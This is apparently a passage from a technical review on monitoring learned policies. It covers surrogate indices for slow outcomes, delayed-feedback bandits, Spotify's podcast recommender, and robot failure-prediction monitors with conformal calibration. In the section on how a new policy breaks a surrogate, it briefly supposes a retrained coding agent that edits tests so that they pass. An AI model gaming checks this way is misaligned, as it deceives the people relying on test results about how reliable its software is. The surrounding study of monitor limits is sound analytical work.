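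Wafi also reports the ν-gap, a measure from 0 to 1 of how differently two linear systems behave in a feedback loop. Compared with the delay-free training system, the gap for the stable system was 0.21 at a delay of 10 seconds, 0.42 at 25 seconds and 0.96 at 300 seconds. For the unstable system, it was 0.49 at 5 seconds. The ranking fits the simulations, but the gap alone isn't enough to predict how well a neural policy will perform.

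None of the paper's stability results covers the neural policy together with the predictor:

| Result | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Small-gain test | Linear controllers with the predictor, on stable systems | The neural policy, except for a linear approximation near a steady state |
| ν-gap test | A fixed linear controller moved from one linear system to another | The neural policy, with the same exception |
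| Limit on L_π | A nonlinear policy that acts on the delayed state of a stable system | The predictor, and the accumulated tracking error that the tested policy receives as an input |

The analysis also leaves out the sticking valve. The simulations are therefore the only evidence for the complete arrangement.

### Checking short forecasts against new readings

A monitor can test its model during a run by comparing each short forecast with the reading that follows. In the opening example, if the deviation starts at 1, the outdated monitor forecasts 0.90 for the next step and the sensor reads 1.03. If sensor noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, the gap of 0.13 is more than six times that. The monitor can therefore detect the change long before the deviation reaches 1.34.

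The monitor has to save each forecast before the reading arrives. In Li's example, the refitted model has no error on past data, but its first real forecast was 0 and the output was 2.

Xu and colleagues tested such a check on 5,200 simulated runs of their robot policy, of which 1,160 failed. They compared the predicted image features with the real ones 0.2 seconds later and scored each run by its median error over the policy's first five decisions, which cover about two seconds. AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, ranged from 0.55 to 0.75 across the eight tasks. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

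Pooling the raw scores from all the tasks reduced AUROC to 0.50, because the normal size of the error differed from task to task. Each task therefore needs its own alarm threshold, and some tasks need a separate one for each trained version of the policy. Retraining can make an old threshold useless even if the new policy works well. The check also can't stop the action it evaluates, because the reading arrives after the action.

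*The Informational Cost of Agency* (Hafez, Reid and Nazeri, 2026) describes a monitor that checks the relationship between states, actions and results instead of individual forecasts. It estimates how well the state and action predict the next state, and how well the next state reveals what came before, without access to the policy's weights or rewards. In 168 trials with a simulated running robot, it detected 89.3 percent of disturbances, with a median detection time of 42 observation windows. A monitor of the reward detected 44.0 percent, with a median of 184 windows.

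Part of that advantage comes from the number of measures. The monitor raised an alarm if any of four measures moved more than three standard deviations from normal, while the reward monitor tracked only one. Using four measures can detect more kinds of change but also allows more false alarms. An alarm from this monitor means the robot's interaction with its surroundings has changed, and estimating whether the change will cause harm still requires a forecast.

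A model that passes a short check can still be inaccurate over a long forecast. Suppose the real deviation grows by 1 percent per step and the model predicts that it shrinks by 1 percent. If both start at 1, they differ by 0.02 after one step, which sensor noise of 0.05 would hide. After 100 steps, the real deviation is 2.7 and the forecast is 0.37. Averaging 100 one-step checks from similar states would reduce the noise to 0.005, which is low enough to detect the 0.02 difference.

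Averaging can't expose behaviour that has not occurred yet. If a policy corrects deviations up to 2 but does nothing above 2, a forecast can pass every check below 2 and fail only when a disturbance pushes the deviation higher. In the 1985 simulation of slow gain drift, the output repeated almost the same oscillation for a long time, so short forecasts would have been accurate until shortly before the loop became unstable.

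A long forecast therefore needs tests at its full horizon, on complete runs of the current policy. These tests accumulate slowly. One day of readings at five-minute intervals provides 288 tests of a five-minute forecast, but only six non-overlapping tests of a four-hour forecast. After each policy update, the monitor must start collecting them again.

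## When can early indicators stand in for a slow outcome?

Some outcomes take months to observe, so waiting for them makes tests very slow. A streaming service that changes its recommendations may care how many subscribers remain after half a year, but it usually has to decide within weeks whether to keep the change. It can use a surrogate, such as activity in the first week, if that activity predicts retention as well under the new recommendations as it did under the old ones.

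### The surrogate index

A surrogate index turns one or more early measurements into a prediction of the outcome. Let Y be the outcome, s the surrogates and x what the service knew about a user beforehand. Then

index(s, x) = average of Y among past users with the same s and x.

The service fits the index to users whose outcomes have already arrived. It then assigns new users at random to the old or the new policy, measures only the early indicators s, and compares the average index in the two groups. Suppose 80 percent of past users who were active in their first week stayed for six months, and 30 percent of the others did. If the new policy raises the active share from 60 to 65 percent, predicted six-month retention rises from 60 to 62.5 percent.

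The prediction depends on two assumptions:

- **Surrogacy.** Among users with the same s and x, the outcome doesn't depend on which policy they had. The policy must therefore affect the outcome only through the surrogates, and no hidden trait may influence both.
- **Comparability.** The link from surrogates to outcome is the same in the historical data and in the new experiment.

In *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) used the method to decide which digital subscribers of *The Boston Globe* should get a discount. Their surrogates were revenue and reading during the six months after the offer. In the first experiment, with about 45,000 subscribers, the offer cut the weekly price from $6.93 to $4.99 for eight weeks. A targeting policy trained on predicted long-term revenue performed about as well as one trained on actual long-term revenue (the difference was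 not statistically detectable) and better than one trained on a short-term proxy. The conditions favoured the method, because the discount ended well before the six months of surrogate data did.

### The surrogate paradox

In the surrogate paradox, a policy improves a surrogate that is correlated with better outcomes but makes the outcome itself worse. Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024) describe how this could happen on a streaming platform in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*.

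Suppose a service has 1,000 users. Half are loyal, and 90 percent of the loyal users stay whether or not they are active in the first week. The other half are at risk. Of these, 60 percent stay if they are active in the first week and 10 percent stay if they aren't. The service can't tell which users are in which group.

| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Active loyal users | 400 | 500 |
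| Active at-risk users | 200 | 150 |
| All active users | 600 | 650 |
| Retention predicted by the index | 600 | 625 |
| Actual retention | 600 | 575 |

The index predicts a gain of 25 subscribers, but the service loses 25. The prediction is wrong because activity in the old data was partly a sign of loyalty, while the new policy produces activity mostly among people who would have stayed anyway. The index hasn't missed some other effect of the policy, since the policy affects retention only through activity. With a separate index for each group, the service would have predicted the correct figure of 575.

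Bibaut and colleagues propose learning the link between activity and retention from past randomised experiments. Random assignment gives both arms of an experiment the same mix of hidden traits on average, so these traits don't confound the differences in activity and retention between the arms. Small experiments add a further bias, because the same sampling noise affects both measured differences. To remove it, the method splits each experiment's users into two halves and multiplies the average prediction error in one half by that in the other. The noise in the two halves is independent, so it cancels on average.

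Their basic version assumes that the hidden trait and the surrogates contribute additively to the outcome. The example breaks this assumption because activity adds 50 percentage points to an at-risk user's chance of staying but nothing to a loyal user's. Past experiments that mostly engaged at-risk users would give the wrong answer for this policy.

### Adjusting for a hidden trait

Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, use indirect measurements of the hidden trait instead. Their setting has an experiment whose outcomes have not arrived and a historical data set that doesn't record who received the treatment. Let U be the hidden trait, such as ability in a study of job training. The method needs two kinds of proxy:

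- W reflects U, but neither the treatment nor the surrogates affect it. A test score from before the training is an example.
- Z also carries information about U, but has no effect of its own on the outcome once s, x and U are fixed. An example is a survey of job-search confidence after the training.

Suppose the outcome is Y = 2s + 3U, and W equals U plus random noise. The formula 2s + 3W is then right on average for every value of s and U, but the weights 2 and 3 are hard to find. Because W is noisy, an ordinary regression of Y on s and W gives W too little weight, and the weight on s includes some of U's effect. To correct this, the analyst first predicts W from Z and s, which removes the noise, and then regresses Y on s and the predicted W.

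In general, the method looks for a "bridge function" h that satisfies, in the historical data,

average of Y given (Z, s, x) = average of h(W, s, x) given (Z, s, x).

The analyst then computes h for everyone in the experiment and compares the treated and untreated groups. Z must carry enough information about U to determine the bridge. The method also still needs a form of comparability, because the links from s and U to the outcome, and from U to W, must be the same in both data sets.

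Hung and Chen tested the method on a randomised trial of Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people. They split the participants at random into two groups, hid the outcomes in one and the treatment in the other, and tried to recover the programme's fourth-year effect from earnings and employment in years two and three. The table gives each estimate with its standard error in brackets.

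| Method | Weekly earnings | Weeks employed, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison in the trial | $15.30 (5.49) | 2.87 (1.14) |
| Ordinary surrogate index | $7.05 (3.70) | 0.80 (0.67) |
| Ordinary index with W and Z added | $7.30 (3.69) | 0.84 (0.67) |
| Proximal index | $16.43 (7.92) | 3.50 (1.96) |

Training takes time away from work, so it can lower early earnings while raising later ones. People of high ability earn more in both periods, which makes low early earnings look like a sign of low later earnings. Hung and Chen suggest this is why the ordinary index showed less than half the effect.

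The proximal estimates are closer to the trial's results but much less precise. The 95 percent interval for earnings runs from about $1 to $32, which includes the ordinary index's estimate. The random split guaranteed comparable samples, but real applications don't have that guarantee. The proxies were a high-school equivalency certificate (W) and English as a first language (Z), and it is hard to verify that first language has no further effect on later earnings.

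The method also can't detect a treatment effect that bypasses the surrogates, because neither data set contains both the treatment and the outcome. A team with at least one completed long experiment can check for such an effect. If surrogacy holds, the treatment should not help predict the outcome once the surrogates and background are known. In the Job Corps data, it still predicted a difference of $8.60 a week, with a standard error of $4.29. Adjusting for the hidden trait through the proxies brought the difference close to zero, though the estimate was again imprecise.

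### How a new policy breaks the link

A learned policy can break surrogacy by finding a different way to score well on the surrogate. Suppose a company judges a coding agent by whether its changes pass automated tests, because passing used to predict reliable software. If a retrained agent edits the tests so that they pass, two programs with the same test results can differ in reliability depending on which agent wrote them.

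Surrogacy also fails if the policy keeps acting after the surrogates are measured. Huang, Wang and colleagues point out in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) that the usual surrogate index estimates the lasting effect of a treatment that ends with the experiment. Most product changes and deployed policies stay in place. A recommender that gradually frustrates its users may have done little damage by the second week but a lot by the sixth month.

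Their alternative method measures the surrogates repeatedly. It estimates how the treatment and the surrogates in one period affect the surrogates in the next, then applies that relationship to each future period, assuming the treatment continues. In two experiments on the messaging platform WeChat, each with over a million users, this reduced bias by an average of 59.8 percent compared with two simpler ways of extrapolating. The method is a forward model for a population of users, and its errors can also compound.

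Comparability fails when the new policy meets users or conditions that the old data don't represent. An index fitted in a holiday season may mispredict outcomes in spring, and one fitted to an old recommender's users may mispredict them after a new recommender attracts a different audience. Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, rely less on any one historical data set by treating each completed experiment as a single observation. Their method finds past experiments whose early effects resembled those of the new experiment and uses them to predict the later effect directly. They developed it on 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash, using 20 days of data to predict the effect on day 55.

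Predicting effects had an advantage over predicting outcomes at DoorDash, where the difference between the treated and untreated groups was usually more stable over time than the level of either. The method also avoids assuming that individual users follow the same pattern in both groups. But it needs at least as many past experiments as early measurements, and typically far more. It also assumes that the new experiment comes from the same population of experiments as the old ones, so a policy unlike anything the company has tried before has no good matches.

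### How often early results mislead

On large online platforms, early results usually have the same sign as long-term results. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities, most of whom considered reversals rare. It cites an analysis of 200 Netflix tests in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95 percent of cases. Participants also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the early value of the same metric.

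The size of an effect changes more often than its sign. A change to Pinterest's notification badges raised daily users by 7 percent at first but by only 2.5 percent later. Participants also distrusted indices learned without experiments. In a 21-month test of advertising on the music service Pandora, several methods based on observational data gave biased estimates of long-term effects, some with the wrong sign.

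Effects reverse more often when a change affects content quality. For a random group of users, Facebook removed some quality terms from its ranking formula, including those that demoted clickbait. After a month the group was more active by most measures, but after two years it was less active. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks but above the comparison group's after three months.

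These cases matter more for learned policies than their rarity suggests. The 95 percent figure describes changes that people chose to test. Training a policy to raise first-week activity pushes it toward whatever raises that activity, and clickbait is easy to find. Similarly, a policy trained in a faulty forward model learns the actions whose results the model overestimates.

### Early observations in a bandit problem

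Early indicators can also help a policy that is still learning. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses one of K actions and sees the loss only for the action it chose. *Delayed Bandits* (Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues, 2023) adds an intermediate observation. Each action immediately produces one of S states, which the learner sees, and the loss arrives d rounds later. For example, the learner might choose which advertisement to show, see right away whether the user clicks, and find out later whether a sale was missed.

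In their model the loss depends only on the state, which corresponds to surrogacy. The results then depend on whether the link from state to loss is stable. Regret here is the learner's extra loss compared with always taking the best single action. Over T rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms, the best achievable worst-case regret is:

| Link from state to loss | Regret |
|---|---|
| Stable: each state has a fixed average loss | √((K + min(S, d)) × T) |
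| Adversarial: a state's losses can change in any way | √((K + d) × T) |

With K = 10 actions, a delay of d = 60 rounds and S = 5 states, the first factor is 10 + 5 = 15 if the link is stable and 10 + 60 = 70 if it is adversarial, the same as without any early observations. Over 10,000 rounds the two expressions come to about 387 and 837, so the stable link cuts regret by 54 percent. A learner would need about a fifth as many rounds to reach the same average regret. The gain disappears with 60 or more states, because learning what each state means takes as long as waiting for the outcome.

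Seeing states early doesn't help when the link from states to losses is adversarial. Suppose one action always leads to state 2 and all the others lead to state 1. The state then gives the learner no information beyond the action it took. If the losses of the two states can change at any time, the learner still has to wait d rounds to find out which state had the lower loss. The link from actions to states can change without affecting these rates, because the learner sees the states immediately.

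The algorithm, MetaBIO, has a simple rule for when to trust an early observation. With a fixed delay,

1. if at least d losses have already arrived for the current state, it uses an estimate of that state's average loss immediately;
2. otherwise, it waits for the real loss.

The estimate is set slightly below the observed average to allow for sampling error. An ordinary bandit algorithm for delayed losses then uses the estimate in place of the actual loss. In the example, MetaBIO waits in at most 2 × S × d = 600 of the 10,000 rounds. If the delays vary and are unknown, the required number of losses equals the number still outstanding.

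When there are many states, MetaBIO can do worse than an algorithm that ignores them. A second version, MetaAdaBIO, therefore starts with the ordinary algorithm and switches to MetaBIO only after the accumulated delay is large compared with the number of states times the number of rounds. In simulations with 3 states and delays of 50 to 200 rounds, MetaBIO had much lower regret than the same algorithm without early observations. With 14 states and a delay of 4 rounds, MetaBIO had higher regret, and MetaAdaBIO correctly never switched.

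MetaBIO's rule counts losses but doesn't test whether the link between a state and its losses is still stable. The algorithm averages all the losses recorded from a state, so if that state began to lead to different losses after thousands of rounds, the estimate would barely change at first.

### Sixty days of podcast listening

Spotify faced a similar delay in recommending podcasts. It wanted to recommend shows that people return to, which it measured by how many days a user listened in the 60 days after discovering a show. A new show therefore had no complete results for its first two months. In *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) used each day's listening data as it came in, which they call "progressive feedback".

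The method can use imperfect surrogates. It assumes that each show has an unknown average listening pattern over the 60 days. It learns a prior from older shows, which describes which patterns are common and how strongly the early days predict the later ones. For a new show, a Bayesian filter updates the estimate with whichever days its listeners have completed and tracks the remaining uncertainty.

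Suppose past shows averaged 10 listening days per user over 60 days, with a standard deviation of 4 between shows, and early listening had a correlation of 0.8 with the 60-day total. If a new show's early listening is one standard deviation above average, the filter raises its estimate from 10 to 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 13.2 days. If the distributions are normal and there are enough listeners to average out individual differences, the uncertainty falls from 4 to 4 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 2.4 days.

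The full algorithm chooses shows by Thompson sampling. For each user, it draws one plausible value for every show from the current estimates and recommends the show with the highest draw. Shows with uncertain estimates sometimes get a high draw, so the algorithm keeps trying them.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on regret. The "value of progressive feedback", V, is the information that incomplete listening records could add about a show's true average, beyond what the completed records give. Apart from a small rounding term, the limit is

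regret per user ≤ e^(−V) × (limit with only completed records).

With normal distributions, e^(−V) is the ratio of the two standard deviations. In the example, this ratio is 2.4/4 = 0.6, so early listening lowers the limit by 40 percent. No records are complete before day 60, so until then, without useful early feedback, the limit stays the same no matter how many people receive recommendations.

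A simulation tested the progressive algorithm on recommendations, using real listening records for 200 shows. It compared the algorithm with a version that waited for the full 60 days, a version that used only whether users returned on the second day, and an unrealistic version that received all 60 days of results immediately. The progressive algorithm did only slightly worse than the unrealistic version. Second-day returns were a poor proxy, and the regret of the version that used them kept growing. In another simulation, a new show replaced the oldest of 60 every day. The progressive algorithm then had less than half the regret of the other two realistic versions, and waiting for the full 60 days did not help because the shows left before enough results arrived.

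Most of the gain came from the prior. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with an uninformative one, in which the early days give no information about the later ones, the method did about as well as waiting. The gain therefore depends on older shows being comparable enough to new ones to be a good guide to them.

### The Spotify trial

The method then went into an A/B test, a randomised comparison of two versions of a product, with hundreds of millions of users over two months. The test changed the order of podcasts on a home-page shelf of shows that a user had not heard before. Both versions ranked each show by

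chance of a discovery × expected listening days after a discovery.

The control version estimated the second factor only from users who had discovered the show at least 60 days earlier, and gave newer shows a fixed default. The treatment version used the filter. The table shows changes relative to the control. An impression is a recommendation that appeared on the user's screen.

| Measure | Recently released shows | All shows on the shelf |
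|---|---|---|
| Number of impressions | +2.15% | −0.02% |
| Discoveries per impression | nearly +30% | slightly lower |
| 60-day listening days per impression | over +50% | +7% |
| 60-day minutes per impression | over +50% | over +10% |
| 60-day return days per impression | over +50% | over +10% |

For recent shows, the number of recommendations hardly changed, so the gain came from choosing better shows and matching them better to listeners. More discoveries explain only part of the gain. If discoveries rose by at most 30 percent and listening days by at least 50 percent, listening days per discovery rose by at least 15 percent. Across the whole shelf, the method led to slightly fewer discoveries but longer listening afterwards. Spotify later adopted the method for podcast recommendations in several parts of the app.

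The large gain for recent shows is measured against a system that had no information about how well those shows retained listeners, so the shelf-wide figures are a better guide to the overall benefit. The metrics also count only listening that began with a click on the shelf, so they don't show how much of it replaced other listening. The version in the trial always ranked by its best estimate and did not deliberately explore. The trial is therefore strong evidence for the filter, but the evidence for Thompson sampling and the regret limit comes from the simulations and the proof.

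### From single recommendations to long runs

The trial shows that early signals can speed up learning when a system makes the same kind of decision many times. Half of the shows in the simulation data had more than 5,800 listening records each. The theory treats every recommendation as a single choice whose result doesn't depend on what the system recommends to other people. It also assumes that later listeners will respond to a show as earlier ones did.

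In a long computer task, an agent's actions change the states it faces later. For example, editing a file at step 5 changes what the agent can do at step 50. The same early state can also end well or badly depending on the policy's later actions. Zhang and colleagues leave problems of this kind to future work.

The number of states is another obstacle, because two long runs rarely pass through exactly the same one. An agent could therefore seldom collect the d earlier losses that MetaBIO requires. Developers can group states into a few categories, such as "tests pass" and "tests fail", but a coarse category may include both sound and fragile programs, just as first-week activity did not distinguish loyal users from at-risk ones.

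Spotify's early signals also mainly help later listeners, because the people who first try a dull show have already heard it by the time the filter lowers its ranking. That is acceptable for podcasts, where a bad recommendation does little harm, but not for an agent that can do irreversible damage in a single run.

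## Can forecasts warn of a robot policy's failure before it happens?

If a robot is about to knock over a cup, a warning has to come before the arm reaches it. A monitor can check the current camera image or the policy's behaviour for signs of trouble. It can also use a forward model to predict where the next movements will lead, and raise an alarm while the scene still looks normal.

### Warning signs in the present

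In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) present FIPER, a monitor that combines two signs measured while the robot is running. The first is an unusual observation. To detect it, they train one network to copy the outputs of another, randomly initialised network on images from successful runs. The trained network copies badly on unfamiliar images, so the gap between the two outputs measures how unusual an image is.

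The second sign is an uncertain policy. FIPER samples many action sequences for the same image and computes their entropy, which is low when the samples cluster around a few options. Variance would be misleading, because a competent policy may be equally likely to pass an obstacle on the left or the right, which makes the variance high.

FIPER raises an alarm only if both scores, each summed over a short window, exceed their thresholds. Across five tasks, this rule caught 91 percent of failures and raised false alarms in 35 percent of successful runs. Policies often succeed in unfamiliar scenes, and raising an alarm when either score alone exceeded its threshold caught every failure but also flagged 95 percent of successful runs.

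*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) combines a fast monitor with a slower one. The fast monitor compares successive plans where they overlap in time and adds up the differences. The total soon exceeds the threshold if the robot keeps switching between going left and going right. It does not if the robot follows a consistent plan but puts an object in the wrong place, so a slower vision-language model uses the video to check whether the task is progressing. One such model took 14 seconds on average to answer.

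A robot made 20 real attempts to push a chair into place, and 10 failed. The fast monitor caught eight of the failures and the slow monitor caught nine. Together they caught all 10, with one false alarm. Agia describes the system as detecting failures while they happen, not predicting them.

### Scoring the result of the next actions

Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, add a forecast to a monitor of the present:

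1. A detector learns from successful and failed runs. It compresses the current camera images into a list of numbers, called a representation, and turns that into a risk between 0 and 1. The training target is 0 throughout a successful run and rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a failed one, so nobody has to label the moment when things went wrong.
2. With the detector frozen, a predictor learns to forecast its representation. It receives the current representation and the policy's proposed actions, and predicts the representation after the robot has carried them out.
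3. The last part of the detector turns the predicted representation into a future risk.
4. The current and future risks have separate thresholds, and the monitor raises an alarm if either risk crosses its own.

The predictor looks one control step ahead for OpenVLA, which outputs one action at a time, and ten steps ahead for the other policies. For π0.5, one of those other policies, it adds about 14 milliseconds to the 67 the policy takes to choose its actions.

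### A score that rewards early warnings

A monitor that waits until the end of a run can be very accurate and useless. Römer and colleagues therefore introduced a time-weighted accuracy, which ReAP's tests also use:

score = ½ × (average credit for failed runs + share of successful runs without an alarm).

A failed run scores 1 − t/T if the first alarm comes at step t of T, and 0 if no alarm comes. Suppose a monitor catches 8 of 10 failures, each 40 percent of the way through the run, and raises a false alarm in one of 10 successful runs. The failed runs score 0.48 on average and the successful runs 0.9, so the monitor's score is the mean of the two, 0.69. Its balanced accuracy, which does not account for timing, would be 0.85. A monitor that never raises an alarm scores 0.5, and so does one that raises an alarm at the start of every run.

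ReAP's tests covered four policies in simulation. OpenVLA and π0 performed ten tabletop tasks, and π0.5 and Fast-WAM each performed eight two-armed tasks. These are the time-weighted scores, averaged over five alarm settings:

| Policy | Best earlier monitor | Detector | Predictor | Either alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.622 | 0.671 | 0.683 | 0.701 |
| π0 | 0.758 | 0.750 | 0.755 | 0.780 |
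| π0.5 | 0.667 | 0.689 | 0.695 | 0.701 |
| Fast-WAM | 0.578 | 0.626 | 0.640 | 0.651 |

The combined monitor has the best score in every row, though it isn't always the most accurate when timing is ignored. On OpenVLA, FIPER had a balanced accuracy of 0.81, compared with 0.77 for ReAP, but FIPER's alarms came much later.

### Forecasting, or just a second alarm?

ReAP combines a forecast with a second chance to raise an alarm. The second chance would help even without a forecast, because taking the earlier of two alarms never delays detection and catches at least as many failures as either alone. The next table separates the two effects for OpenVLA. Normalised detection time is the average of t/T over all failed runs, with a missed failure counted as 1. The other columns are calculated from the paper's averages.

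| Alarm | Failures caught | False alarms | Average alarm time in caught failures | Normalised detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 70% | 21% | 21% of the run | 0.450 |
| Predictor | 76% | 23% | 21% of the run | 0.406 |
| Either | 81% | 27% | 17% of the run | 0.326 |

The predictor's detection time is better because it caught more failures. In the failures it caught, its alarms came no earlier on average than the detector's. This is unsurprising, since it forecast only one step ahead and a failed run lasts 535 steps. For the other three policies, the predictor forecast ten steps ahead. Its alarms came earlier than the detector's by about 2 to 3 percent of the run, and it caught nearly the same share of failures.

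Using both alarms improved the detection time by another 0.080, almost twice the 0.044 gained by replacing the detector with the predictor, but it also raised more false alarms. Across the four policies, the predictor's time-weighted score was 0.005 to 0.014 higher than the detector's, about as much as the scores varied between repeated trainings. Adding the detector's alarm to the predictor's raised the score by another 0.006 to 0.025. Liu and colleagues didn't test the detector alongside a second detector that makes no forecast, so it's unclear how much of this last gain depends on forecasting.

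At one alarm setting, whether the predictor or the detector caught more failures depended on the policy. On OpenVLA, the predictor caught 58 of 75 failures with 13 false alarms, and the detector caught 45 with 14. On π0, the predictor caught 42 of 60 and the detector 47, with two false alarms each.

Two further tests on OpenVLA show that the predictor responds to the proposed actions. Its time-weighted score fell from 0.683 to 0.520 when the team retrained it with every action set to zero, and to 0.618 when they kept the trained predictor but gave it actions from another run of the same task. But the detector scores 0.671 without any actions as input, so these drops exaggerate what the actions contribute. A predictor trained on zeros should be able to do about as well as the detector, and wrong actions can mislead a predictor that has learned to rely on actions.

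Looking further ahead didn't help much either. On π0, horizons from 1 to 30 steps gave scores between 0.736 and 0.755, with the best score at 10 steps.

The team also asked a vision-language model to estimate when each failure began. On OpenVLA, ReAP's alarms came before that moment by an average of about 43 steps, or 8 percent of the run. ReAP forecasts only one step ahead, so it must be detecting early signs that a run is going badly. Some of the lead may also be due to chance. ReAP raised false alarms in 27 percent of successful runs, so some alarms in failed runs are probably unrelated to the failure, but they still improve the score if they come early.

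### Half a second before the grasp

*ContactGuard* (Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi, 2026) tests forecasting more cleanly. Its monitor runs once per grasp, half a second before the gripper closes. A forward model predicts what the camera features will be half a second after closing if the robot carries out its planned actions, and a simple classifier estimates the chance of failure from that prediction.

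They compared this with classifiers that received no forecast but used the same image encoder, labels and 50 live attempts per object. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| What the classifier receives | Cup | Box | Pencil | Towel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current images | 0.829 | 0.843 | 0.833 | 0.862 |
| Current images and planned actions | 0.875 | 0.963 | 0.833 | 0.898 |
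| Forecast result of those actions | 0.960 | 0.966 | 0.930 | 0.904 |

The difference between the first and second rows measures how much knowing the actions helps, and the difference between the second and third measures how much forecasting their result adds. Knowing the actions accounts for nearly all the gain for the box and the towel. The forecast accounts for all of the gain for the pencil and about two-thirds for the cup. More complex classifiers without a forecast did not match the results obtained with one.

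The forecast probably helps because the forward model learned from unlabelled robot recordings, whereas each classifier had only about 250 labelled grasps per task. The forward model could learn how movements change a scene without labels showing which grasps had failed.

Zheng and colleagues also replaced the planned actions in successful attempts with those from a failed attempt, leaving the images unchanged. The estimated risk rose in 64 to 94 percent of cases, depending on the object. At the chosen thresholds, the monitor caught 76 to 100 percent of failed grasps and would have stopped 4 to 25 percent of successful ones. The monitor takes about 22 milliseconds, which leaves most of the half second for stopping the arm.

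### Alarms that stopped nothing

None of this shows that a warning helped a robot complete a task it would otherwise have failed. When ContactGuard would have aborted a grasp, the robot paused for five seconds with its gripper open, then continued so that the researchers could see whether the grasp failed. Stopping would have prevented those failed grasps, but the robot would still have needed another way to finish the job.

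The team also tested ReAP on a real two-armed robot, recording its alarms without acting on them, which let them compare every monitor on the same runs. ReAP had the best time-weighted score for stacking plates (0.818, compared with 0.801 for the next best) and picking up cubes (0.718, compared with 0.668). For folding cloth it scored 0.603, behind the 0.624 of SAFE, a classifier that uses the policy's internal activations. Each task had only 40 test runs, so catching one more failure could raise a score by 0.02 or more. The differences on plates and cloth are therefore weak evidence that one monitor is better than another.

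### Monitoring a long household task

Household tasks can take much longer than grasping an object. In *Foresight*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor on four simulated tasks, such as cooking hot dogs, in which successful runs averaged 8,557 steps. A forward model predicts image features under the next batch of actions, and a second network takes all the predictions made so far in the run and outputs a failure score. The monitor's AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.72 for the next-best monitor.

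The record of the run seems to matter more than any single forecast. In four tests on real robots, the full monitor had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.93, while a version that scored each prediction separately had 0.50 to 0.59. An early missed grasp may decide the outcome thousands of steps later, and the monitor can record it without having to forecast that far ahead. The full monitor takes 184 milliseconds to run on a datacentre chip, so it runs once per batch of actions instead of at every step.

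### Setting the threshold with conformal calibration

Every monitor here needs a threshold, and most of these teams set it with some form of conformal calibration. Suppose a team records the peak risk score in each of 19 successful runs and uses the highest peak as the threshold. A new successful run then causes a false alarm only if its peak is higher than the other 19. If the 20 runs are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, each has the same chance of having the highest peak, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 20.

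For n successful runs and a permitted false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the k-th lowest peak, where

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

The method doesn't assume any particular distribution of scores, but it needs enough calibration runs to guarantee a low false-alarm rate. FIPER and Agia's monitor each used 10 on real robots. With 10 runs, even a threshold set at the highest peak score guarantees only that the false-alarm rate is at most 1 in 11, or about 9 percent.

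Risk scores often rise at certain moments of a successful run, such as during a grasp, so a constant threshold can be too strict at one moment and too loose at another. Functional conformal calibration estimates the normal average μ(t) and spread σ(t) at each moment, then calibrates the peak of

(score − μ(t)) / σ(t).

If q is the calibrated limit for that peak, the threshold at time t is μ(t) + q × σ(t). With a separate 5 percent threshold at each of ten independent moments, 40 percent of successful runs would cross at least one of them.

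The guarantee limits false alarms in successful runs but not missed failures, so even a monitor that outputs random numbers can satisfy it. Römer and colleagues prove the limit for two kinds of threshold, but FIPER's best results use a third, simpler kind that the proof doesn't cover. ReAP raises an alarm on either of two scores, which can double the permitted rate from α to 2α. It also omits the correction for small samples, so it has no formal guarantee. In the simulated tests, ReAP's permitted rate averaged 15 percent per alarm, but the detector flagged about 21 percent of successful runs on OpenVLA, 3 percent on π0 and 27 percent on π0.5.

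### When the task or the policy changes

Exchangeability fails if the new runs come from a different policy or task. Suppose the old policy's risk score never exceeded 0.4 in successful runs, and the alarm threshold is 0.45. A new policy sometimes drops an object, picks it up again and finishes the task, and its score reaches 0.6 along the way. Each such run causes a false alarm, although the threshold was calibrated correctly for the old policy.

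Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem on a real arm. A monitor trained on runs of π0.5 had an AUROC of 0.94 on another policy, ACT, but a monitor trained on ACT had an AUROC of 0.56 on π0.5. They suggest that π0.5 often recovers from a missed grasp and ACT doesn't, so a monitor trained on ACT flags π0.5's recoveries as failures.

Recalibrating on successful runs from the new policy would restore the limit on false alarms, but that monitor would still barely distinguish failed runs from successful ones. Its AUROC of 0.56 means that the scores of the two groups overlap almost completely, and recalibrating changes only the alarm threshold, which doesn't affect AUROC.

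ReAP also predicts failure poorly on tasks it wasn't trained on. It was trained on seven of OpenVLA's ten tasks, and its thresholds were calibrated on the other three. On new runs of those three, its time-weighted score was 0.568, compared with 0.5 for a monitor that never raises an alarm. No other monitor in the comparison did better. The score fell less when the policy changed but the tasks stayed the same. On π0, a monitor trained on OpenVLA scored 0.746, compared with 0.780 for one trained on π0 itself. On OpenVLA, a monitor trained on π0 scored 0.629, compared with 0.701 for one trained on OpenVLA.

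The guarantee can fail even without such a change. Foresight's forward model was trained on the calibration runs as well as the training runs, so it may predict the calibration runs better than new ones. If it does, the calibration runs and new runs are no longer exchangeable.

### A second is not an hour

ContactGuard's forecast covers one second. At ContactGuard's rate of 30 steps a second, ReAP's ten steps would last a third of a second. The insulin dose from the first example has its strongest effect after 79 minutes, more than 4,000 times as long as ContactGuard's forecast. Spotify's outcome took 60 days.

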